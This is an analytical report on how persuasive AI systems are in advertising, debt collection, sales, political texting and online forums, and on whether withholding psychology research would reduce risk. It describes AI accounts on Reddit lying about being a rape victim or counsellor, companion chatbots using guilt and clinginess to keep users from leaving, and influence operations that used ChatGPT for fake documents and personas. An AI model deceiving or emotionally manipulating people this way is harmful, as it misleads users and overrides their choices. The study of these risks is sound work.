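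| "You won't believe what this nurse found" | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| "£20 pays for an hour of nursing care" | 250 | 6% | 15 |

The first advert makes more people curious, but many of them leave when they see a request for money. The second attracts fewer people, but more of them are willing to give. A model that learns only from clicks, like Meta's AdLlama, could learn to write adverts like the first.

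Researchers often measure clicks instead of sales because sales are rare. If 1% of viewers click, a trial needs about 160,000 viewers for each advert to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase in clicks. If 2% of those who click then buy, the trial needs more than eight million viewers for each advert to have the same chance of detecting a 10% relative increase in sales. In campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant effect of AI images on the share of clickers who bought, signed up or took another intended step, but they had much less data for this test.

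*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) measured sales in field experiments at an online retailer. Four uses of AI together raised sales by about $5 per consumer a year because more visitors bought something. Customers did not return more goods, which matters because people may return things they bought under pressure or because of false claims. But the experiments measured the value of adding AI to the shop and did not compare AI with a human marketer.

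Profit also depends on the costs of goods, advertising space and labour. If a small business can't afford a copywriter, its realistic alternative to an AI advert may be one written by the owner. AI could therefore increase the business's sales without being better than a professional. Exner and colleagues found that smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI images than larger ones.

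### Consumer tests that disagree

Asking people about adverts costs less than running live campaigns. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants judged adverts for an imaginary phone. The two experiments had different results.

The first experiment compared one-line adverts written by GPT-3.5 with human-written ones, each aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed). The 400 participants chose their favourite of four adverts, and the AI adverts received 51.1% of the choices. Matching adverts to personality worked for openness, as Matz and colleagues also found, but not for neuroticism, where the AI advert scored slightly lower with the people it was meant for.

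The second experiment used newer models and added images. Each of 800 participants saw an AI advert and a human-made advert that used the same persuasion principle:

| Principle | Example of an appeal | Preferred the AI advert |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Experts recommend the phone | 63.0% |
| Consensus (social proof) | Many people use it | 62.5% |
| Cognition | It has useful features | 59.5% |
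| Scarcity | The offer ends soon | 51.5% |

Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI advert. This preference was significant for every principle except scarcity, perhaps because many participants distrusted urgent offers from any source.

This is some evidence that models can apply a named principle at least as well as people. But every advert used a principle, so the experiment can't show whether the principles helped. The images may also explain much of the result, since 32% of participants' comments mentioned better colours or a better match between image and text in the AI adverts. One of the researchers, who had no advertising training, chose the AI adverts from the output of three models. Meguellati and colleagues consider this a conservative test because a professional might have chosen better, but choosing from multiple outputs still gave AI several attempts.

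A study by the market research firm Ipsos and Syracuse University found the opposite for video. It showed 3,000 American consumers 20 adverts for 10 brands. As Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* explains, Google's Gemini analysed each brand's real 30-second advert and inferred a brief (the summary of aims and message) that could have led to it. Gemini then planned a new advert from that brief, and OpenAI's Sora 2 produced the video.

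The human-made adverts scored 14% higher on Ipsos's measure of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on its measure of long-term brand benefit. Both measures predict business results from viewers' responses, and the study did not track actual sales. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that the human-made adverts averaged 11 points above the benchmark and the AI adverts only five points below it.

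The AI adverts did best when the brief described a simple problem and a product that solved it, as with the air freshener Febreze. They did worse when the brief needed a story or strong emotion. The best advert was a human-made holiday story for the pet supplies company Chewy. Professionals may still have an advantage in adverts that need a story or strong emotion, but ten pairs of adverts are too few to be sure, even with many viewers.

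The comparison also favoured the human side in some ways. Large brands had paid for the human-made adverts and chosen to broadcast them. The AI adverts had no human creative input, though the researchers remade some that came out badly. The human-made adverts dated from before 2021, so some viewers may already have seen them. Meguellati and colleagues tested still images for an imaginary phone, which had no familiar adverts. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, since AI may be better at a single picture with a slogan and worse at a 30-second story.

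In a third test, the winner depended on the measure used. In April 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Digital had 1,000 consumers rate emails for an invented sportswear brand, written by two experienced copywriters and two AI models. After reading the AI emails, people were on average 3.1% more willing to buy or join a loyalty programme. But the human emails were 6.4% more likely to get one of the top two ratings for willingness to act, because they produced stronger reactions, both positive and negative.

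If only the most enthusiastic readers buy, the top ratings matter more than the average. Suppose readers rate their willingness to buy out of 5, and only those who answer 4 or higher buy. If everyone gives one email a 3, while 40% give another a 4 and the rest give it a 2, the second email would sell more despite its lower average of 2.8.

### Debt collection and sales calls

Persuading someone to repay a debt is harder than getting a click, since the person gives up money and receives nothing new. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls by a Chinese online lender from 2021 to 2023. The lender's AI callers had a clearly artificial voice and followed scripts that sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories. They were much less capable than modern language models.

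In the main experiment, the company randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers from the start. By the fifth day overdue, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the money owed than the human callers. Human callers then took over all the cases, and the gap fell to 0.8 points by day 30 but hardly shrank further over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each later payment.

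The human callers rang more often, but they also did better in the first call each borrower answered. In those calls, the share of borrowers who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything. If so, the principle of commitment, which the charity's pledge email relies on, may be weaker when people know an AI is asking.

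More recent experiments cast doubt on this. In the petition experiment, models that led people step by step towards a pledge got them to sign, and Claude raised more money than professional canvassers. But those participants were paid volunteers giving an email address or part of a small bonus, whereas the borrowers had to use their own money. A debt collection trial with a current model and a natural voice would show whether the older AI failed because of its limited abilities or because it was not human.

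The AI callers were cheaper than people, but at this company the savings did not make up for the money the AI failed to collect, except on small debts, where it matched people. This calculation included callers' pay but not the costs of recruitment, training or software development. At the wine company, using AI looked sensible because the AI emails sold almost as much as the writers' emails.

AI can also help debt collectors by deciding which borrowers to call, even if it never talks to them. In a Dutch trial described in *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, an algorithm that made this decision achieved more repayment with fewer calls than human officers did. A company that reports better results from AI may therefore have become better at choosing which customers to contact rather than at persuading them.

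In the largest recent trial in online sales, a company tested its own product. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the product, a sales chatbot called Javo that was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to Javo, a leading general model with the same tools, or no chatbot. Among visitors who engaged with the chatbots, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the general model's, in relative terms.

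On 20 sites with human sales staff, Javo and the staff converted customers at about the same rate (11.26% and 11.20%), but each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with the staff. If Javo's lead over the general model was similar on these sites, the general model would have converted about 9.3% of customers, fewer than the staff did. This suggests that a general model may still need training on sales conversations to match professional salespeople.

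That comparison is uncertain because it counts only visitors who engaged with the chat. If one chatbot attracts mostly people who have already decided to buy, while another also attracts people with idle questions, the first will have a higher conversion rate even if it persuades nobody. Comparing total sales among all visitors assigned to each chatbot would avoid this problem.

Companies also use simulated customers to test sales skills. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a benchmark that compared 15 models with human sellers at different levels of skill. The benchmark's scores don't measure how many real customers would buy.

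### When customers know an AI is involved

Most of the people in these advertising trials did not know that AI had made what they saw. Lee, Ghose and colleagues found that telling consumers that AI had made an advert cut its click-through rate by 31.5%, which would more than cancel a 19% gain. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and others in which an AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but its success rate fell by 80% when it began by saying that it was an AI.

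Suspicion that an image is AI-made may have a similar effect. Exner and colleagues had people rate whether the images in the Taboola adverts looked AI-made. AI images that looked AI-made had a click-through rate of 0.62%, compared with 0.79% for those that did not. However, human-made images that looked AI-made also did worse than other human-made images (0.55% compared with 0.67%). Viewers may therefore have disliked features of these images, such as garish colours, regardless of who they thought had made them.

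Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always make an appeal less persuasive. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes an experiment in which 345 people could share 100 tokens, later converted into money, with a sick girl. The appeal told her story in the first or third person, and the researchers labelled the fundraiser as a human or an AI.

| Labelled fundraiser | First person ("I need help") | Third person ("She needs help") |
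|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

The AI label hurt the third-person version of the story but helped the other, so a charity that tested only the third-person version would have concluded that people don't want to give to an AI fundraiser. The pattern surprised the researchers, and it disappeared in a later experiment when the appeal was for an anonymous group.

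### Strategy and long campaigns

Writing an advert is a small part of marketing. Someone first has to decide which customers to pursue, what the product should stand for and what to charge. People had already made most of these decisions in the wine and Instagram trials. In the Ipsos study, Gemini's briefs were based on professionals' adverts, so it also used their strategy. Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial in which AI and human marketers each planned and ran a long campaign.

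Such a trial would be difficult because a strategy affects a whole brand or region at once. Suppose a company randomly assigned regions to a year of AI-planned or human-planned marketing, and one plan raised sales by 2% more than the other. If regional sales varied by about 10% for unrelated reasons, the company would need about 390 regions for each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the United States has only about 210 television markets.

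Prices are easier to test. Dubé asked GPT-4o to help find the best monthly price for the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, using results from an experiment in which the company had tried ten prices from $19 to $399. The model's first answer was badly wrong because of an error about how demand changes with price, and Dubé had to guide it through the economics. Newer models may not need this help. ZipRecruiter later tested a price of $249, which researchers had calculated from the same data, on randomly chosen new customers. The company earned $38 per potential customer at that price, compared with $23 at the old price of $99. A company could run the same kind of trial with one price set by a model and another by its marketing team.

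## Evidence from AI systems in use

In typed conversations with paid volunteers, AI has been more persuasive than champion debaters. Two essays from autumn 2026 argue that this advantage has mostly not carried over to politics and social media. Large effects are hard to find there, but much of the evidence shows that AI reaches few people and gives little indication of how well it persuades those it does reach.

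### The case that the advantage has not carried over

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI between the median person and the median professional in persuasive ability. This estimate is lower than the experimental results partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, counting building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. A model could therefore win typed arguments and still be ordinary at persuasion overall.

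The estimate also relies more on an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than on the experiments, which Linch considers contrived. Such an impression is hard to check and would leave out any success that nobody recognised as AI's work.

Tadepalli (2026) gives more specific evidence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mainly from the US midterm elections in November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, which they themselves said were not very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. If the adverts had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races Democrats did about four points better than predicted.

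The election result is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. Polls would also already have counted any voters the adverts won over early in the campaign. And AI has had its clearest lead over people in conversations, not adverts.

The chatbots that some campaigns used to text voters are a closer match to the experiments. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If the chatbot won the votes of one in ten people who replied, which would be a remarkable success, the campaign would gain 170 votes, or 0.17 percentage points among the voters it targeted. No poll could detect a change that small, so the lack of a visible swing is compatible with the chatbot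 being as persuasive as those in the experiments.

The reply rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often the same voters would have replied to texts from human volunteers. If volunteers had got replies from 1.5% of them, the chatbot would have done slightly better, and if they had got 5%, much worse.

Campaigns were also still experimenting with the chatbots, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the vote. Some used them mainly to record what voters cared about, and only some tried to change voters' minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), people in the texting industry disagreed about whether AI would transform political texts or leave them as annoying as before.

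Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has seen an anonymous bot account change a person's mind, but the bots people notice are probably the clumsy ones. The argument covers only politics and social media, and AI has often matched professionals in live marketing trials.

### Why attention may be the limit

A persuader's total effect depends on three quantities:

people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who are persuaded

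Most experiments measure only how often people are persuaded once they are in a conversation. Suppose a cancer charity has a chatbot that persuades 12% of the people who talk to it and a fundraiser who persuades 8% of the people who talk to them. If 2% of supporters will talk to the chatbot and 5% will talk to the fundraiser, then out of 10,000 supporters the chatbot persuades 24 and the fundraiser 40. The chatbot could still persuade more people in total by contacting more supporters, but only if the charity has more to contact.

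Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views strongly. This may make a large difference. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

The cost of getting people's attention also reduces the savings from using AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this cost and puts AI at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving roughly a quarter to a half is useful, but it is far less than the difference in cost between a chatbot's reply and an hour of a canvasser's time.

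People may also object to being contacted by a chatbot at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a campaign's plan to contact them about an issue they cared about. Each person read a randomly assigned description in which either a person or a chatbot would contact them, to either inform or persuade them. In both countries, people rated contact by a chatbot as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom. They also trusted the organisation less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact.

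The chatbot did clearly worse on some outcomes, but not on people's willingness to take part in the conversation. So the study doesn't show that an AI label deters people from starting a conversation, though it suggests that using AI could hurt campaigns later. The participants were also reacting to a description, and people who receive an actual text may ignore it.

Once a conversation begins, the AI label may help persuasion. In the experiments that Tomaino describes, people argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI. If both findings hold in practice, a campaign's main difficulty is starting the conversation.

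### The University of Zurich's covert trial on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users ask for counterarguments and award deltas to those that change their minds. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts there without telling the forum's users or moderators. The accounts posted well over a thousand comments.

The trial compared three kinds of comment. For generic comments, a model was given only the post it was answering. For personalised ones, another model first guessed details such as age, gender and politics from the poster's history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas.

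In a draft summary they later withdrew, the researchers reported that 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, as did 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model. About 3% of human comments earned one. Linch reports that the AI accounts' results put them at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

Different AI accounts falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The users they argued with had not consented to take part in research, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. A prompt given to the model included the false claim that users had given informed consent. Moure and Strauss (2025) report in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* that Reddit threatened legal action and that the university said the findings would not be published.

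Other researchers therefore can't examine the data or repeat the analysis. The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The human figure includes offhand remarks and late replies by people who made little effort, whereas the AI wrote a full argument every time. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to receive a human or an AI reply. A delta can also mean that a poster changed only a small part of an opinion.

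The lies make the result even harder to interpret. A moving story from a supposed victim may persuade someone who would have rejected the same argument from a stranger. Linch thinks the deception makes the trial more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about the possible danger, but we can't tell from the trial how persuasive the arguments would have been without the false identities.

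Linch contrasts the result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters judged arguments like those on ChangeMyView and placed GPT-4o at roughly the 78th percentile. The forum figure could be higher because of the false identities, the different measure or the weak human comparison. If the draft figures are right, personalisation added only about one percentage point, which fits the small benefits of tailoring in the large political experiments.

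The trial weakens the argument that AI persuasion can't be happening if no one sees its effects. The AI accounts passed as people for months on a forum devoted to careful argument, so the public can overlook AI persuasion when it happens.

### Influence campaigns that companies have exposed

AI companies hold records of how people use their models, so they can see some of what the public misses. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its first report on such campaigns, OpenAI said that its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far a campaign spreads. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could generate content but did not solve the problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

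Connecticut Public (2025) describes a Chinese operation, which OpenAI called "Sneer Review", that used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them. A post with many replies looks popular, so this was an attempt to create social proof. The case shows that the operators understood social proof, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have suggested the tactic.

Two OpenAI reports from 2026 describe operations that spread further than those from 2024, whose low ratings Tadepalli uses to argue that these campaigns don't work. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI rated it at the lower end of Category 3 and found some signs that it had reached real audiences. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian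 one, "Bogus Bylines". Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that Dark Clark was the first operation disrupted by OpenAI to receive a rating as high as 5.

| Operation | What ChatGPT did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Wrote social media posts and comments, and made logos | Posts got few views, and related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
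| Dark Clark | Wrote fake leaked documents, audio scripts and internal reports | Some false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |
| Bogus Bylines | Improved articles, wrote pitches to editors and generated comments | Outlets ran nearly 100 articles, but the comments drew little attention |

In all three operations, people supplied much of the credibility. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Dark Clark ran a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers.

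Influence campaigns seem to have worked better when they used an existing audience than when they tried to build one. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), false stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. In Peru, Lautman writes, the Russian operators posed as education officials and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine. Such instructions need little skill in argument because they seem to come from the ministry. By the operators' own account, some schools complied.

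The Breakout Scale measures how far a story spreads, so a high rating doesn't show that AI persuaded anyone. A false story can prompt an official denial even if few people believed it. OpenAI said the October operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. The operators' own accounts are also unreliable, because they used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors that exaggerated their successes.

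The disclosures also leave out the campaigns that companies failed to catch, which may be the more skilful ones. Each company sees only part of an operator's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic also found a business selling influence to political clients. According to Moure and Strauss, the business used Claude to coordinate dozens of fake accounts as well as to write their posts. An operator who switches to a model that runs on private computers may leave no record with any company.

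### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, try to keep their users' attention. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They used a language model to play the user, collected 1,200 farewells from six popular companion apps, and classified the chatbots' replies.

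Roughly two in five replies to a user's goodbye used an emotional tactic to delay the user. Some chatbots said the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photo. Others expressed hurt, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

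The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one. The most effective tactic increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold. The baseline is very low, because most people stop chatting once they have said goodbye. If they send an average of 0.2 further messages after an ordinary farewell, for example, 14 times as many is still fewer than three.

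Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed. Replying in protest still counts as engagement. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. A company that measures only the length of each chat could therefore reward tactics that eventually drive customers away. The participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and people who have used the same companion for a year may react more strongly.

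### Where the tactics come from

No one appears to have shown where the apps' chatbots learned these farewells. De Freitas and colleagues recorded what the chatbots wrote, but not how developers had instructed or trained them. A developer may have written a prompt telling the chatbot to act like a clingy partner. Training that rewards longer chats could produce the same behaviour without anyone asking for it, much as training on heart emojis taught Meta's chatbot to say "bye". Or the model may be imitating lovers in novels and films who beg someone not to go.

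Users can also shape a companion's behaviour. Moure and Strauss describe how people could create their own characters on Meta's platforms from a name and a short description. Journalists at 404 Media found that some therapist characters insisted they were real, certified therapists. A false credential is an appeal to authority, but a model asked to play a therapist may claim to be qualified only because a therapist in a story would.

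Developers could separate some of these causes by changing one at a time. They could remove the character prompt to see whether the guilt-inducing farewells stop, then compare the model before and after the engagement training. If the farewells appeared only after that training, this would show that the reward had encouraged the tactic, but the model might still have learned how to make someone feel guilty from fiction, forum posts or psychology papers in its pretraining.

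OpenAI and Anthropic could search records of influence campaigns to find out whether an operator asked for a tactic or the model proposed it. A finished post may reflect only the operator's skill, so finding that models often proposed effective tactics would be better evidence that they use what they know about influence. Even this finding would not show how much the models depend on the psychological literature.

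## Whether withholding psychological research would lower the risk

If models learn to influence people partly from psychology journals, keeping the journals away from them might make them safer. The argument has three premises:

1. Psychological research reveals effective ways to influence people that would otherwise be hard to find.
2. Models can learn these techniques from the research and use them.
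3. Models without access to the research would be worse at persuading and manipulating people.

The experiments with strategy prompts partly support the claim that models can use the techniques. Planning and commitment prompts got people to sign petitions, but most named techniques added little when the aim was to change opinions. The other two premises are more doubtful. Even if all three are true, restricting the research could do more harm than good, because the same research helps people recognise manipulation.

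### Why persuasive messages can be hard to find

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason to think that good persuasive messages are hard to discover but easy to use once somebody supplies them. In the model, a persuader has a collection of facts and chooses which ones to mention. The aim is to raise a listener's belief in some claim above a threshold. The listener updates by the ordinary rule of probability:

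belief in the claim = probability that the claim and the stated facts are all true ÷ probability that the stated facts are all true

Suppose a donor will give to the cancer charity only if they are at least 75% sure it is well run. The charity could mention that its office costs doubled last year, that it merged with a smaller charity, or both. The table shows how the donor might reason about 100 imaginary charities.

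| What the donor hears | Charities that fit | Well run | Donor's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Office costs doubled | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| The charity merged | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Both facts | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Each fact alone makes the donor more doubtful, but together they are reassuring, because the merger explains the costs. A fundraiser who tested the facts one at a time would drop both. Testing every combination is easy with two facts, but each extra fact doubles the number, to about a million with 20 facts and about a trillion with 40. Checking a combination that somebody else suggests still takes only one calculation.

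Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) showed that the published proof contained a mistake. The proof set the threshold at complete certainty, where the problem is easy because the persuader can state every fact. Each fact can only rule possibilities out, so if all the facts together don't prove the claim, no selection of them will.

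Grastien then gave a new proof that the general problem is hard, in which every fact rules out some possibilities where the claim is false and some where it is true. The persuader must rule out the first kind while losing as few of the second as possible. Doing this perfectly is equivalent to choosing sets that together contain every item exactly once, a puzzle already known to be hard.

The result describes the worst case, and many real cases are easier for the persuader. In one example from Wojtowicz, the facts are separate measurements of the same thing, so the persuader can just pick the most favourable ones, much as a company picks its best customer reviews. The model also assumes that the persuader can predict how the listener will react and that the listener never wonders why the persuader chose those facts.

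More importantly for the argument about journals, the theorem is about choosing facts, not psychological techniques. The fundraiser would not learn from an article on social proof to mention the merger and the costs together. The fundraiser might learn this from a successful appeal by another charity that had merged, but a model would find that appeal in ordinary text or in a company's records. The theorem gives more reason to worry about models that can easily write and test thousands of messages than about models that have read psychology.

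Many of the techniques were never hard to find. Cialdini learned several of them by training alongside salespeople and fundraisers, who had used them for years. In the essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Barnes guesses that persuading most people takes fairly standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared identity, all of which a model could learn from examples.

### How much of the research works

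A restriction protects people only from techniques that work, and many published effects are smaller than they first appeared. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the 58 psychology papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11. This means the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation in an outcome, down from about 8%. In business journals, which include marketing, 47% of 36 papers replicated.

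Some of this fall was predictable, because the researchers repeated only studies with positive results, and chance is more likely to have inflated those results. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

Evidence on nudges is especially relevant to persuasion. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or much changing its cost, for instance by making organ donation the default. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found a small to medium average effect (Cohen's d = 0.43).

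Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. If 20 teams test a useless nudge and only the one with a lucky result publishes, readers will see one success and no failures. After correcting for this bias, Maier and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11.

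| Type of nudge | Example | Published average | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Saying what other people do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | Reminders and commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure | Defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Social proof is an information nudge, and commitment is an assistance nudge. A chatbot can use both with words alone, and these are the types whose corrected average effects are close to zero. Changing a default requires control over a form, shop or website, which a model writing an email doesn't have.

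In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) object that neither the original average nor the corrected one means much, because the studies are so different. The largest effect came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when they received bigger portions. The researcher who ran it doesn't consider this a nudge. Another effect came from a study of text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no detectable effect on the whole group, but the meta-analysis included only the 20 white students, who did sleep longer. Simmons and colleagues also argue that some nudges, such as defaults, plainly work, so the true average could be zero only if many others backfired.

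Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction used by Maier and colleagues assumes that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, the correction implies that many negative results are missing. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little, and a minority work well. By the blog's calculation, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 even in Maier and colleagues' model.

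That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because the positive effects would average above zero even if all the effects together averaged zero. A fundraiser choosing a nudge also doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may be effective.

Trials by government "nudge units" avoid much of the problem because researchers can count every trial, published or not. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) assembled 126 randomized trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap.

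The typical effect in practice is about a sixth of what the journals report, but it can still matter on a large scale. If a charity emails 100,000 people, raising the share who donate by 1.4 percentage points means 1,400 more donors. For some purposes there may be no dependable effect, as Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

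This literature gives a model a long list of ideas, many of which will have no effect. The list is most useful to a company that can test the ideas on its own customers, but that company can also test ideas that were never published.

### What a restriction could still keep from a model

Millions of research papers are already in public collections, and anyone can download models trained on them. A new restriction could affect only future models whose developers complied. The experiments on removing text suggest that even those models could regain some of the filtered information through search engines, users' prompts and passing mentions in other documents.

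A rough formula shows how these leaks reduce the benefit:

reduction in persuasiveness = dependence × share of that contribution removed × share of use the rule covers

Suppose an ordinary model moves people by 10 points, and 2 of those points depend on the psychological literature. If search engines and everyday text restore half of what a model loses when that literature is withheld, and the restriction covers 60% of the models that persuaders use, the average reduction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 points. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a restriction could achieve little even if the literature contributed a fifth of a model's persuasive power.

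A persuader could also switch to a model the rule doesn't cover. The people most determined to manipulate others have the strongest reason to switch, so the rule would probably reduce the risk from them by less than it would for persuaders on average.

Withholding psychological research would make the restricted models less useful to everyone who uses them, including students revising for a psychology exam and nurses trying to understand a patient's anxiety. Removing only the research on influence would do less harm, but it is hard to separate from the rest because studies of how to help people stop smoking, for example, are also studies of how to change behaviour.

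### Four possible targets

The existing literature is only one of the things that a developer or government could restrict.

| Target | Could someone still withhold it? | Evidence that it makes models more persuasive | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing psychological literature | Hardly, because copies are everywhere | No direct test | Worse help with health, teaching and research |
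| New findings on AI persuasion | Only before publication | The best prompt in the *Levers* study added 2.3 points | The public learns less about the danger |
| Private behavioural data | Yes, because companies control it | Training on clicks raised Meta's click-through rate by 6.7% | Companies profit from using it |
| Training for persuasion | Yes, if developers comply | A reward model raised a small Llama from 5.9 to 9.0 points | Hard to separate from training models to please users |

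New research on AI persuasion is closer to a set of instructions than older psychology is. A campaign could copy the best prompt from the *Levers* study on the day it was published. But the study also found that the most persuasive prompts tended to make models less accurate, which voters and regulators have good reason to know. Researchers could keep some of the benefit of publishing by releasing the results but withholding trained reward models and the conversations needed to build them.

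Withholding private data is more practical because the companies that hold the data can still keep it out of training. Privacy law already limits some uses of personal data, but it doesn't stop a company from learning which of two headlines gets more clicks.

The clearest evidence about what makes models more persuasive is for training that rewards persuasion. A rule against such training would address the skill directly, whatever its source, but would be difficult to enforce against people who train open models on their own computers. It would also have to deal with models that accidentally learn to influence people when developers reward them for approval or longer conversations.

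### What open research does for defence

People have to describe manipulation before they can detect it, and an AI judge like the one Akbulut and colleagues used has to be able to recognize the tactics they describe. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring both how often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds lets developers design more targeted safeguards. If developers removed the psychological literature from all their models, they might make the models worse at detecting manipulation as well as at persuading. They could train a separate judge on that literature, but that would cost more, and someone could steal or misuse it.

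People can also learn to recognise manipulation themselves. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos that explained tactics such as scapegoating and false choices. In a field study on YouTube, people who had seen a video were about 5% better at identifying the tactic than people who had not. The gain is small, and people who recognise a tactic may still be swayed by it. But a public video can reach millions of people cheaply, and no one could make one without open research on the tactics.

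Knowing the tactics offers less protection against a model that persuades by making a large number of claims, some of them false. People also need fact-checking and sources whose interests differ from the model's. They need the same help when a persuader selects true facts, because they can't see what was left out. In the example of the merged charity, a second adviser might point out that the smaller charity had large debts.

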